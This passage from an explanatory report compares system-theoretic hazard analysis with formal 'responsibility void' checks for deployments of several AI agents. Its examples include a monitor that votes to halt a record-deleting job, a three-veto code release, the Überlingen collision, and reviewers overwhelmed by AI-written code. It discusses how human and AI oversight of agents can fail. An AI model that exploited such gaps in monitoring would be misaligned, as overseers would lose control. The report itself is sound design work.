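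G denotes the void and is true exactly when m = 0. Jiang and Naumov define second-order responsibility for the first agent, here the monitor, as G ∧ ∃m ∀o ¬G. The monitor could have prevented the void by voting to halt, whatever the operator did, so it is second-order responsible whenever it abstains. The operator's formula, G ∧ ∃o ¬G, is always false because the operator cannot change the monitor's vote.

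The STPA review gives a more reassuring picture at first:

| Controller | Responsibility | Command | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Vote to halt the job when it deletes records the company must keep | Vote | Log of deletions |
| Operator | Vote to halt the job when it deletes records the company must keep | Vote | Log of deletions, monitor's vote |

Each duty has an owner with the command and feedback that the duty requires. But if the analyst had written "halt the job" instead of "vote to halt the job", the review would have shown that neither controller has a command that can halt it alone.

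With the original wording, the problem appears when the analyst goes through the ways in which the monitor's vote could be unsafe:

| Type | Unsafe control action by the monitor |
|---|---|
| Not given | It does not vote to halt while the job is deleting records the company must keep |
| Given when it should not be | It votes to halt while the job is deleting only expired records |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | It votes after voting has closed |
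| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Not applicable, because a vote has no duration |

The second row is a hazard only if stakeholders count keeping expired records as a loss, which they may if the law requires deletion. The first row describes the choice that leads to the responsibility void. STPA analysts and logicians therefore both identify the monitor's abstention, but only the void check shows a gap in responsibility.

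Reversing the unsafe action gives a constraint on the monitor, which must vote to halt the job when the deletions are harmful. If the monitor followed this constraint, no outcome would fall in the void, but the void would remain in the design and an outcome could fall in it if the monitor missed harmful deletions. To remove the void, the company would have to change the voting rule.

If one vote is enough to halt a job, the harmful job continues only if both the monitor and the operator abstain, and each could have stopped it. But either can also halt a job that was working properly. Each can do this alone and neither can stop the other, so this harm has the same structure as the spending cap with $12,000 orders.

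| Rule | Harmful job continues | Sound job halts |
|---|---|---|
| Both votes needed | Void whenever the monitor abstains | No void; both are responsible |
| One vote enough | No void; both are responsible | Void whenever the monitor votes to halt |

Changing the rule moves the void from one mistake to the other, so the company has to decide which mistake is worse. Naumov and Tao give an example in which requiring agreement makes sense. To launch American Minuteman II missiles, the President must give the order and two officers must then turn keys 12 feet apart at the same moment. Each of the three can prevent a launch, so all three are responsible if one happens. If the country suffers a nuclear attack and does not retaliate, none of them is counterfactually responsible, because none could have guaranteed a launch. That void seems acceptable because requiring agreement makes an unwanted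 launch harder, but in the clean-up job it makes the protective action harder.

Allowing either party to halt the job also has a human-factors drawback. Leveson and Thomas (2018) note that letting several operators abort an operation directly can help, because none has to wait for a chain of command. But they warn that controllers working in parallel may make assumptions about what the others will do, which can lead to diffusion of responsibility. The formal result "both are responsible" could therefore describe a design in which each waits for the other to act.

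### Three vetoes on a release

In the third deployment, a coding agent proposes a change to a company's payment software, a testing agent tests it, and a human reviewer makes the final decision. The change goes live only if all three approve it. Suppose the change is faulty and the constraint is that it must not go live. Then γ = ¬(c ∧ t ∧ h), where c, t and h stand for the coding agent, the testing agent and the human, and each is 1 for approving or 0 for vetoing.

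| Actions (coding agent, testing agent, reviewer) | Faulty change | Counterfactually responsible |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | goes live | all three |
| The other seven combinations | does not go live | – |

Any of the three could have blocked the change, so there is no void. The check passes and reports diffusion.

An STPA analyst would look at what the reviewer knows:

| Controller | Responsibility | Command | Process model needed | Feedback |
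|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Veto faulty changes | Approve or veto | Whether the change is faulty | The message "tests passed" |

The message is the same whether the change is sound or has a fault that the tests miss. The reviewer has the duty and the command but cannot tell when to use the command. The analyst would flag this when reviewing the control structure, and could later write a loss scenario in which the tests miss a fault and the reviewer approves the change because the only available information is reassuring.

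The void check misses the problem because the constraint is too easy to satisfy. A reviewer who vetoed every change would block all the faulty ones without knowing anything about them, and under the formula, this counts as an ability to prevent the harm. But the company also wants to release its sound changes, so the model needs a second requirement that sound changes go live. The full constraint is then that a change goes live if and only if it is sound.

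This is still not enough, because under the formula the reviewer can respond differently to faulty and sound changes even if they look identical. Naumov and Tao use drawing straws to illustrate the problem. Alice holds a long and a short straw so that Bob cannot tell which is which. One straw would give Bob the result he wants, but it would be unfair to hold him responsible for picking the other.

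Naumov and Tao therefore require an agent to know a strategy that prevents the outcome. This generally means the agent must have one action that works in every situation it cannot tell apart from the actual one. They make an exception when every available action leads to a position from which the agent can succeed, but that does not apply here because the reviewer's vote is final.

The reviewer cannot distinguish a faulty change that passed its tests from a sound one. Approving violates the constraint if the change is faulty, and vetoing violates it if the change is sound. No single action works in both situations, so the reviewer is no longer responsible when a faulty change goes live. Both additions to the model are necessary for this result:

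| Constraint | Reviewer can tell faulty changes from sound ones | Reviewer sees only "tests passed" |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes must not go live | Responsible | Responsible |
| Faulty changes must not go live, and sound ones must | Responsible | Not responsible |

Whether there is now a void depends on the other two agents. If the testing agent can recognise the fault and the coding agent cannot, the testing agent alone is responsible for the release. If the tests do not cover the fault and the coding agent has no sign of it either, none of the three agents can recognise it. The release of the faulty change is then a void, even though any of them could have stopped it.

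The second requirement also means that nobody is responsible for the delay if the coding agent vetoes a sound change, because the others cannot overrule the veto and the coding agent could not have guaranteed a release by approving. The check therefore reports a void even when everyone is fully informed, so an overall pass or fail is of little use for judging whether the reviewer can do the job. An engineer has to look at who is responsible for each faulty release.

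The result also depends on which actions the model includes. If the reviewer can open the code and reliably find the fault, the model should include "read the code" as an action. The reviewer could then separate the faulty changes from the sound ones, and would be responsible again. The formula does not show whether a reviewer with a long queue has time to read the code.

### Duties and powers

The examples cover every combination of an assigned or unassigned duty with the presence or absence of a void:

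| | Void | No void |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the duty | Spending cap, $12,000 orders | Spending cap, $8,000 orders |
| Every duty has an owner | Clean-up job, both votes needed | Software release, first constraint only |

So an engineer cannot infer either result from the other. One example in each cell is enough to show this, but invented examples cannot show how often real deployments fall into each cell.

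An AI agent's duties and powers can easily fail to match. A company may describe the agent's task in a written instruction and set its permissions somewhere else, perhaps through a different team, so changing the instruction does not change the permissions. This is how agent B could acquire a duty to control total spending without the power to do so.

### Who might fail

Leveson and Thomas's rule that an unsafe action must be listed even when a safeguard exists applies to every controller. In the software release, an analyst would list approving a faulty change as an unsafe action for both the testing agent and the reviewer, however good each is at catching faults the other misses.

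A void check also assumes the worst about the other agents, since an action counts only if it prevents the harm whatever they do. But it assumes the best about the agent being examined, so a system passes if one agent has one such action, however unlikely that agent is to take it. The three vetoes pass the original check even if all three parties approve everything they see. A pass means that somebody could prevent the harm, but the harm may still occur often.

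The pessimism about others also explains why agent A is not counterfactually responsible when it breaks the cap on its own. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) defines a less demanding test called causal backward responsibility. It holds the other agents' strategies fixed and checks whether a different choice by the agent would have avoided the result. If A orders and B would have held back regardless, A could have kept spending within the cap by not ordering, so A is responsible. If both were going to order regardless, neither could have changed the result alone, so they are responsible only as a pair.

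Combining definitions can remove the void. Shi proves that when only two agents take turns, someone is responsible for every avoidable outcome, either counterfactually or for "seeing to it" that the outcome happened. The voids in the spending and clean-up examples disappear under this combined definition, since agent A saw to it that spending exceeded the cap and the monitor saw to it that the job continued. The STPA finding about the spending cap does not change, because nobody has the duty to control the total under any of these definitions.

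### An open search and a fixed model

STPA analysts can consider causes that were not in their original description of the system. In the spending example, they might discover that B's view of A's orders is sometimes a few minutes out of date. The agents then in effect decide at the same time, B can no longer rely on what it sees, and (0,1) becomes part of the void. In the clean-up example, they might consider what happens if the monitor votes correctly but the message never arrives. A void check can account for either problem only after somebody adds it to the model.

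Carlucci and colleagues question whether monitoring with a 30-minute delay is adequate, given how quickly a coding agent can act. A model that records only whether the monitor votes would treat a vote after 29 minutes the same as an immediate one, even if the job had deleted every record by then.

The disadvantage of an open search is that its results depend on the analyst. Carlucci and colleagues expect that different analysts working from the same sources would draw different control structures and find different hazards. They describe their own findings as one defensible application of each method. In their view, STPA and similar methods let others inspect an analyst's judgements but cannot remove the need for them.

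A void check has no such variation once the model is fixed. Anyone who applies the same definition correctly will get the same answer, and that answer covers every combination of actions. But much of the judgement moves to an earlier stage, when somebody chooses the agents, actions and constraints. In the software release, adding one sensible requirement and an accurate account of what the reviewer sees reversed the result for the reviewer.

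The choice of agents can matter just as much. Shi shows this with a later stage of Barry Beach's petition for clemency. In December 2014, a bill in Montana's House of Representatives proposed letting the governor grant clemency whatever the board decided. Shi adds the legislature to the model as an agent that acts before the board and the governor. If the legislature rejects the bill and the board then denies the petition, nobody is responsible for Beach staying in prison, even under the combined definition. The board no longer counts as having seen to it that he stays there, because it could not guarantee that result from the start of this longer process. The legislature and the board are each responsible for the void, since each could have avoided it. In fact, the House approved the bill in January 2015, and the governor granted clemency that November.

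The clean-up job has the same structure if the model includes the engineer who wrote the voting rule. Suppose the engineer could have let the operator halt the job alone. When the monitor abstains under the two-vote rule, the engineer and the monitor are both second-order responsible. If the model leaves the engineer out, only the monitor is second-order responsible. An STPA analyst also has to choose how far up to extend the control structure, and may miss the engineer by stopping at the monitor and the operator.

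### Is the likeness only verbal?

One could argue that the two methods have little in common besides the word "responsible". In an STPA review, "nobody is responsible" means that nobody has a certain duty, while in a void check it means that nobody had a certain ability. The four combinations of duty and void support this argument, because the methods disagree in two of them, and two tests for the same defect should not disagree that often.

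The objection is right about duties, because the formula for counterfactual responsibility does not include them. A company that used only a void check would never find out that it had forgotten to put someone in charge.

It is much less convincing about commands and information. Of the four conditions for control (goal, action, model and observation), only the goal has no counterpart in the void checks. The formula tests the action condition strictly, by requiring an action sufficient to prevent the harm. Naumov and Tao's version also tests whether the agent can observe enough, and knows enough about the consequences of its actions, to choose correctly.

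Repairs can test whether this correspondence is more than verbal, because if it were only verbal, we would not expect a repair that satisfies an STPA analyst to change the result of a void check. The budget program gives somebody control over total spending, and it also removes the void. Giving the reviewer reliable information about faults corrects the poor feedback and, under the full constraint, makes the reviewer responsible for faulty releases again. Telling agent B to watch the total changes only the list of duties, so the void remains. The results of both methods change when a repair changes what agents can do or know.

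*System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (Kopeikin, 2024) extends STPA in a way that brings it closer to the logicians' models. Its method, STPA-Teaming, looks for unsafe combinations of commands from several controllers instead of examining each command separately. It covers gaps and overlaps in authority, transfers of authority between controllers, and mismatches. A combination such as "the monitor abstains and the operator votes to halt" is also one of the rows that a void check evaluates. Kopeikin tried the method on a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causes of unsafe behaviour that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. A void check could then identify who, if anyone, was able to prevent each dangerous combination that STPA-Teaming finds.

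Logicians can also model some duties by treating the assignment of a duty as an action. In Jiang and Naumov's example of the conference paper that nobody reviewed, the action is the programme chair's choice to assign a reviewer or not. Shi suggests that a void often shows that managers have not assigned tasks in an accountable way, and that a second-order void often comes from leaders who failed to define the managers' roles. Treating assignment as an action works when the assignment changes what somebody can do, for example by giving a reviewer access to the paper. If it changes only the wording of an agent's instructions, the formal model stays the same, and only a review of duties will show whether anyone made the assignment.

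## What happens when authority is shared or unclear?

Suppose a shop owes a customer one refund. If only one AI agent can pay refunds, it can make sure the customer gets exactly one. If the shop adds a second agent with the same power as a backup, and the agents cannot see each other's payments, neither can guarantee that result. An agent that pays may cause a double refund, and an agent that holds back may leave the customer with nothing.

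In the notation of the void check, the constraint is that exactly one of the two agents pays, and the void is {(0,0), (1,1)}, where neither pays or both do. There was no void with a single agent, so adding the backup created it. Two controllers can therefore be as dangerous as none, even when both work perfectly. The shop can fix this by making the second agent wait and read the payment record. The second agent can then always do the opposite of the first, so it is responsible for any failure.

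### Parallel, hierarchical and bypass structures

The refund agents work in parallel, meaning both send commands directly to the process. This gives the shop a backup, but their commands can conflict, and each agent may leave the work to the other, as in the clean-up job when one vote was enough to halt it.

In a hierarchy, the upper controller commands the lower one, and only the lower one commands the process. For example, an airliner's crew can set Autobrake before landing and leave the braking to the brake computer, the BSCU. The brakes then receive commands from only one source, but the crew depends on the BSCU. An upper controller with no other route to the process loses control of it if the lower controller fails.

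In the design that Leveson and Thomas analyse, the crew can bypass the BSCU by disarming it and braking by hand. The danger with a bypass is that the lower controller may keep issuing commands as if it were still in control. In one of their scenarios, the BSCU orders braking after an earlier command has cut it off from the brakes.

A void check distinguishes only some of these structures. Suppose a human operator can ask a monitoring agent to stop a harmful job but cannot stop it directly. If the job continues, the monitoring agent alone is counterfactually responsible. If that agent has crashed, nobody could have stopped the job, and the outcome is a responsibility void. A bypass removes this void by letting the operator stop the job directly. A parallel structure also removes it, and the check cannot distinguish the two because its formula represents who can stop the job but not whose decision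 takes precedence.

### Eight faults in assigning responsibility

The software engineer Ian Sommerville's *Models for Responsibility Assignment* lists six ways a system can leave a duty undone, and two faults in authority. The list concerns organisations that combine people and software, such as hospitals, but it also suits AI agents that delegate to one another.

Sommerville distinguishes "causal" responsibility (role responsibility), the duty to make something happen or prevent it, from "consequential" responsibility (accountability), which determines who gets the blame or credit. Software can hold causal responsibility but can't be accountable. A party that delegates a duty normally keeps the accountability and gains authority over the delegated work, so it can judge the result and reassign the task. The engineer Amy Pritchett describes the same split in American aviation law in Aerospace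 America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*. A pilot can hand authority to an automated system and take it back, but stays responsible for the safety of the flight. If one AI agent delegates to a second and the second to a third, accountability therefore stays with the person or organisation above the first agent.

To illustrate the eight faults among AI agents, suppose the shop's service agent handles returns and delegates refunds to a payments agent and inspections to a warehouse agent.

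| Fault | Meaning | Example | Can a void check express it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassigned | No agent has the duty | Nobody handles refunds to closed bank accounts | No, because the formula leaves out duties |
| Duplicated | Two agents each act as the holder of the duty | The service agent and the payments agent both pay | Yes, as a void or as diffusion |
| Uncommunicated | The holder of a role does not know that the duty comes with it | Company policy gives inspections to the warehouse agent, but its instructions omit them | No |
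| Misassigned | The holder lacks the competence or resources | The payments agent must block fraudulent refunds but cannot see past purchases | Yes, if the model includes what the agent can see |
| Overloaded | The holder has too many duties to fulfil them all | One employee must approve the refunds of forty agents | Only if the model limits how much the employee can do |
| Fragile | The holder has no backup | Only the payments agent can cancel a payment, and it is offline | Yes, by repeating the check without that agent |
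| Responsibility without authority | The holder cannot make others do the necessary work | The service agent must keep refunds within a budget but cannot stop payments | Yes |
| Conflicting authorities | The holder answers to one party for the task and to another as its manager | The service agent orders a refund that the finance department has told the payments agent to hold | No, because the formula does not include which order prevails |

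Even where the answer is yes, the check may not report a void. In the budget example, the payments agent can prevent overspending by refusing to pay, so at least one agent is always responsible. To find the fault, an engineer has to notice that the service agent has the duty but is missing from the check's list of responsible agents. A void check is more informative when the engineer compares its results with a list of duties.

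To test for fragility, the engineer repeats the check once for each agent, with that agent removed or limited to doing nothing, and looks for new voids. With n agents this means n extra checks, or more if several agents could fail together, for instance because they run on the same cloud service.

Fixing one fault can cause another. The shop could end duplicate refunds by removing the service agent's authority to issue them, but refunds would then stop whenever the payments agent failed. Keeping the service agent as a backup that acts only after checking the payment record avoids both problems, as long as the record is accurate and up to date.

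### A hospital where the conflict was useful

Sommerville illustrates conflicting authorities with bed management in a British hospital, which researchers had observed. A bed manager was accountable for finding each incoming patient a bed. An admissions secretary allocated the beds using a database, which the ward nurses had to update when a patient left.

The database was rarely accurate. Nurses put patients before paperwork, so they often updated it late or forgot. Sometimes they delayed an update on purpose. Because the hospital freed beds by postponing routine operations, a nurse who knew that an elderly patient was waiting for a new knee might keep a bed off the database until that patient arrived.

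The directorate manager had authority over bed allocation but could not order the nurses to put the database first, because they reported to the nursing director in another branch of the hierarchy. Sommerville recommends comparing who oversees each task with who manages the people doing it, since a mismatch can reveal this kind of fault.

The mismatch did some good in this hospital because it let clinical judgement override administrative demands. Even the administrators accepted that this was often the best balance. When the database showed no free beds, the bed manager phoned or walked round the wards and discussed with the nurses whether to release any bed she found. She had been a nurse herself and knew why the records were wrong.

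An AI agent that replaced the bed manager and relied on the database would turn patients away while beds stood empty. The manager's walk round the wards would not have appeared in an organisation chart or the hospital's written procedures. Before automating a role, a designer therefore has to find out what informal work its holder does to make conflicting authorities tolerable.

### The mid-air collision at Überlingen

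On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both had been flying at 36,000 feet, and an air traffic control centre in Zurich was handling both.

Each aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of controllers on the ground. It first warns the crew of nearby traffic. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, which is an order to climb or descend, and gives the other aircraft the opposite order. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau, reconstructs the last 50 seconds from recordings.

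| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 21:34:56 | As the Tupolev starts down, TCAS orders it to climb and orders the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the order to descend, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledges it |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
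| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller does not take in the message |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official function on the flight pointed out that TCAS was ordering a climb. The pilot in command replied that the controller was "guiding us down". The copilot raised the matter again when TCAS called for a faster climb, eight seconds before the impact.

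Either the controller or TCAS could have prevented the collision if both crews had followed the same one. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, although late, would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* quotes another passage of the investigation, according to which there would have been no collision if both crews had obeyed TCAS. The controller had given the Boeing no order, so its crew would have followed the controller by staying level.

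| | Tupolev follows the controller and descends | Tupolev follows TCAS and climbs |
|---|---|---|
| **Boeing follows the controller and stays level** | No collision | No collision (assumed) |
| **Boeing follows TCAS and descends** | Collision | No collision |

The rules did not make clear which order the Tupolev's crew should follow. Its operations manual described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding collisions and TCAS as an additional instrument, but also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS order. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a "backup" to air traffic control, but required pilots to follow its orders unless they invoked emergency authority. Procedures from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) left pilots free to use their best judgement and did not cover a TCAS order that came at the same time as one from a controller.

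The BFU listed this poor integration of TCAS among the systemic causes, along with Zurich having for years let one controller work alone during quiet nights. The immediate causes were that the controller noticed the danger too late and the Tupolev's crew descended against the TCAS order. In October 2002, the bureau recommended that ICAO require pilots to obey TCAS regardless of what a controller ordered before, during or after its advisory, unless obeying would be too dangerous.

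A check of the four combinations in the table finds no responsibility void. Either crew could have prevented the collision by choosing its other action, so both are counterfactually responsible. This result seems wrong for the Boeing's crew, which the BFU judged to have reacted correctly. The recommended rule tells the crews which action to choose but leaves them physically able to do everything they could do before, so it does not change the result. A modeller could represent the rule by deleting the disobedient actions, but that would assume the obedience that was missing at Überlingen.

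An STPA analyst would draw one arrow from the controller to the Tupolev's crew and another from TCAS to the crew. In review, the analyst would ask whether the two can send opposite orders and whether anything can resolve the conflict. The same questions apply to an AI agent that takes instructions from two others. If the agent has no rule for choosing between them, it may obey whichever instruction arrives first, as the Tupolev's crew did.

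Several of Sommerville's other faults were present in the Zurich control room that night. Technicians had switched off the main telephone system. Warning neighbouring centres was an unassigned responsibility, because the centre's manual called for someone to do it but nobody had that specific task. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the conflict about two minutes before the collision but could not get through. Zurich had appointed a technical expert to support its controller during the work but had not told the controller, who took the expert for another technician. The controller was also covering two workstations, with different radio frequencies and radar scales, while the only colleague who could have taken over was resting.

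### Checking combinations of commands

Ordinary STPA examines each command separately, though an analyst can still find problems that involve several controllers. The slides for *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) give an example in which an operator approves a program's plans for a fleet of uncrewed aircraft. The unsafe action is approving a plan too late for it to be useful, which could happen if the program revises its plans so often that the operator never finishes reviewing them. A person reviewing the work of a fast coding agent could have the same problem.

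Kopeikin's STPA-Teaming makes the search for hazards more systematic by listing the combinations of commands that controllers can give or withhold. If two controllers can each give or withhold two commands, there are four choices to make and therefore 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Analysts then look for circumstances in which each combination would be hazardous.

SiliconANGLE's database agents can illustrate the four kinds of authority problem that the method covers, if the performance agent and the cost agent can each add or remove capacity:

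- **Gap:** demand rises and neither agent adds capacity.
- **Overlap:** both agents add capacity for the same surge, or one adds it while the other takes it away.
- **Transfer:** the performance agent hands over to the cost agent at night, but stops managing the database before the cost agent starts.
- **Mismatch:** the cost agent removes capacity from a database that the company has reserved for the performance agent.

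The failed handover depends on timing, which a list of each agent's commands does not capture, so STPA-Teaming also compares when commands start and end. For two commands there are eight comparisons. One is "the first ends before the second starts", which in a handover may leave the database unattended. Another is "the second starts before the first ends", which may put two agents in charge at once.

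The number of combinations grows quickly. Three controllers with three commands each give 2⁹ = 512, even before timing is compared. Kopeikin limits the work with an algorithm based on abstraction, which also automates part of the listing. Abstraction means treating similar cases as one until a difference between them matters. In the database example, an analyst could first ignore which agent acts and consider only whether anyone adds capacity and whether anyone removes it, which reduces 16 combinations to four. If nobody adds capacity during a surge, the hazard is the same whatever each agent's reason, so the analyst doesn't need to divide the case further. If somebody adds capacity, the analyst has to separate one addition from two, because a double addition may exceed the budget.

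Analysts next look for the causes of each unsafe combination, using nine features of collaborative control defined by Kopeikin and colleagues. These include whether the controllers' process models agree, how the controllers coordinate, and whether authority, rank, team membership or communication links can change during operation. A combination such as "neither agent adds capacity" might arise because each agent's process model shows the other in charge after a handover. An analyst who examined the agents separately could find a sensible reason for each to hold back and miss that both reasons depend on the other agent acting.

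In Kopeikin's study of crewed and uncrewed aircraft, the causes that the earlier hazard analysis had missed came from these collaborative features, as we would expect if a method built around them works better there. But the study is weak evidence of how much better the method is, because Kopeikin both developed and applied it, and a second analysis can find new causes simply because analysts spend more time on the system. A fairer test would give separate teams the same system and the same number of hours, with only one team using STPA-Teaming.

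### Commands mistaken for suggestions

STPA-Coordination is an older extension of STPA that starts from what parties need in order to work together. Johnson (2017) introduced it in *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination*, with four kinds of flawed coordination and nine elements to check, including authority, communication, predictability and common understanding. Johnson compared its results with an official hazard analysis of bringing uncrewed aircraft into military and civil airspace, and reported that STPA-Coordination identified additional hazardous scenarios and recommendations.

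*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a course that trains Norwegian drone operators. The course had a day and a half of classroom teaching, a day in a simulator and two and a half days of flying. Trainees managed up to three drones and alternated between the roles of mission operator, who assigned the drones' tasks, and vehicle operator, who handled launches, landings and batteries. The researchers collected voice recordings, system messages, observers' notes and debriefings. Their analysis concentrates on two sessions on 1 February 2024, one of which was cut short by strong gusts.

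The main problem with authority arose when the operators swapped roles. They sometimes could not tell whether a message was a command or a suggestion from an equal, which delayed tasks. System alerts also overwhelmed them at times, and they were unsure which sensor a drone would prioritize and whether it would continue a task. The researchers recommended an interface that shows who has command authority, and training that includes role changes.

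The confusion over commands could easily occur among AI agents that exchange messages in ordinary language. "Please pause the refunds" might be an order from a supervising agent or a request from an agent of equal rank. Labelling each message with the sender's current authority would help if the receiving agent can verify the label.

The study shows that analysts can use STPA-Coordination on a real training programme, but it gives little evidence that the method finds more than other methods would. The researchers did the analysis because they had already observed coordination problems during the course. They did not compare STPA-Coordination with another method or report how many operators took part. They write that the resulting changes improved the operators' coordination, but give no measurements from before and after.

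### Agents with different owners

At Überlingen, the two crews worked for companies in different countries and had trained under different rules. The Boeing's operator based its training on an American circular that explained clearly how to respond to TCAS, although the circular had no legal force for either aircraft. The Tupolev's manual gave the highest priority to air traffic control. The collision happened in German airspace, which controllers in Zurich managed under an agreement between the German and Swiss air traffic services. No manager had authority over both crews, so a common rule had to be set internationally.

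Leveson's control structures include legislatures and regulators as controllers above companies. They issue laws and standards as commands and receive reports and inspections as feedback. Leveson points out that standards can take years to develop or change, so they may lag behind current technology. After the collision, ICAO took 16 months to give TCAS precedence over air traffic controllers. MiGFlug adds that Japan had asked for the same change in July 2002, because two of its own airliners had nearly collided the year before. A company can change an AI agent's model or instructions many times in 16 months.

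The owners of AI agents can act sooner, but each controls only its own agent. Suppose the two purchasing agents with $12,000 orders belong to different companies that share the budget of $10,000 a day. Each company can block only its own agent's order, so overspending can still be a responsibility void, and this time no manager has authority over both agents.

The companies could solve this by sharing a budget program like the one in the earlier example. They would have to agree on who runs the program, who can change its limit and what happens when it fails. If one company runs it, that company gains a veto over its partner's purchases.

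The companies could instead split the budget into two limits of $5,000, with each company enforcing its own. Each could then guarantee its limit without a common controller, which neither can do for the shared budget. The split makes the budget less flexible, because neither company can use what the other leaves unspent or place an order for more than $5,000.

A contract that makes each company liable for its share of any overspending would settle who is accountable, but it would not give either company a new power to prevent the loss. Sommerville warns that contracts between organisations often define shared responsibilities poorly or leave them implicit, so the parties may clarify them only in court after a failure. The parties can use the void check to test the contract by asking, for each harm they want to avoid, whether the company that accepts liability can also prevent it.

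Contracts and common programs both require owners to know in advance that their agents will interact. Kopeikin and colleagues distinguish controllers that engineers design together from those that "meet in the field". Road vehicles that coordinate with one another are an example of the second kind. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) points out that different companies may have designed them. An agent that buys from unfamiliar sellers online is another example. Its owner cannot negotiate with every other owner beforehand, and the owners may disagree about which outcomes are losses. A price war between two selling agents, for instance, is a loss to the sellers but benefits their customers.

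In such cases the most practical controller is often the operator of the service through which the agents interact, such as an online marketplace or a payment network. The operator can set common rules, give one kind of message precedence over another, and suspend an agent that breaks the rules. It can also see both sides of a transaction, while each agent's owner sees only one. But it has no authority outside its own service. If two agents agree on a price in one marketplace and pay through another company's network, an analyst again has to ask who can stop the transaction and whether that party would know that it should.

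## What happens to responsibility when feedback is missing?

A controller may be unable to use its authority over a process well if it gets no feedback that something is wrong. This happened at Google in 2021, when an automated cut in computing resources caused an outage that people had several weeks to prevent.

### The quota outage

Google limits how much computing capacity some of its internal services may use. A program called the quota rightsizer lowers the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its allowance. According to Google's engineers, the outage developed in five steps:

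1. The rightsizer received a wrong figure for the resources that a critical service was using.
2. Its algorithm worked as designed and calculated a new quota, far below what the service was actually using.
3. As a precaution, the system held the cut for several weeks so that somebody could intervene if the new quota was wrong.
4. The system told nobody about the pending cut.
5. The cut took effect and caused a significant outage.

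Holthaus's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* appears to describe the same outage and gives the delay as 30 days. There were indicators of the coming cut during that time, but no engineer was monitoring them.

Of the four conditions for control, two failed for the rightsizer and the same two failed for the engineers:

| Condition | Rightsizer | Engineers during the delay |
|---|---|---|
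| Goal | Met: save resources without starving a service | Met: keep the service running |
| Action | Met: it could cut the quota | Met: they could stop the cut |
| Observation | Failed: the usage figure was wrong | Failed: no notice reached them |
| Model | Failed: the service seemed to need far less than it did | Failed: they did not know a cut was pending |

Google's engineers had focused much more on the algorithm than on the usage figure, which came from several data collectors and some complicated aggregation. Improving the algorithm would not have helped, because it would still have cut the quota to match the wrong figure. The delay was a sensible safeguard, but the people it gave extra time to did not know they needed it.

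A void check that tests only for the power to intervene would find no void here, because the engineers could have stopped the cut on any day of the delay. If the check also requires them to know which cuts to stop, the result depends on whether the model includes "look at the indicators" as an action. If it does, the engineers are responsible because they could have found out. An STPA analyst would ask whose job it was to look at the indicators.

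A notice to the service's owners might have prevented the outage. But if the rightsizer sent hundreds of notices a week, nearly all about harmless cuts, the engineers might not have time to investigate the one that mattered.

### Authority without understanding

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, study this lack of time in companies where people approve code written by AI agents. They say there is a responsibility vacuum when a decision takes effect and nobody has both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. For a decision D and any person or other entity E:

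Vacuum(D) ⇔ Occurred(D) ∧ ∀E ¬(Authority(E, D) ∧ Capacity(E, D))

Authority is the formal right to trigger an irreversible or binding decision. Capacity is the ability to understand, in the time available, what the decision does and how it could go wrong, well enough to justify taking responsibility for it. Capacity requires time, attention and access to the code itself, so even an expert can lack it.

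Unlike a void, a vacuum does not require harm. If a reviewer approves a good change without reading it, and nobody else with authority understands it, there is a vacuum but no void. The term also has an older use that is closer to a duty without an owner. In *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 experts and used the term for monitoring and maintenance work that health systems define poorly and perform inconsistently.

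Romanchuk and Bondar explain the vacuum by comparing two rates. G is the number of decisions that need approval in a given period, and H is the number that reviewers can properly verify in that time. Companies can raise G by running more agents in parallel, but H grows at best in proportion to the number of reviewers. When G is no greater than H, reviewers can understand every decision. Once G exceeds H by some factor τ, which varies between workplaces, they have too little time per decision to understand it and rely on substitutes such as a "tests passed" message. Romanchuk and Bondar assume that a person must approve each decision individually, that nobody is responsible for whole batches, and that the organisation puts speed ahead of careful review.

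Reid and colleagues call a similar problem "oversight saturation" and attribute it partly to tired reviewers and excessive trust in automation. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that the problem can occur without either, since even a conscientious reviewer runs out of time.

### A worked example

Suppose a reviewer has 8 hours (480 minutes) a week for reviews and needs at least 24 minutes to understand a change. H is then 20 changes a week. The 24 minutes are invented, but the 8 hours are realistic. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company, and the median respondent reported spending 6 to 10 hours a week on reviews.

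| Changes per week (G) | Minutes available for each | Understood if the reviewer divides the time equally | Understood if the reviewer gives each change 24 minutes until time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 32 | 15 | 15 |
| 20 | 24 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 12 | 0 | 20 |
| 160 | 3 | 0 | 20 |

Here τ is 1, because understanding fails as soon as G exceeds H. If the reviewer could manage with 12 minutes per change under pressure, τ would be 2, and dividing the time equally would work for up to 40 changes.

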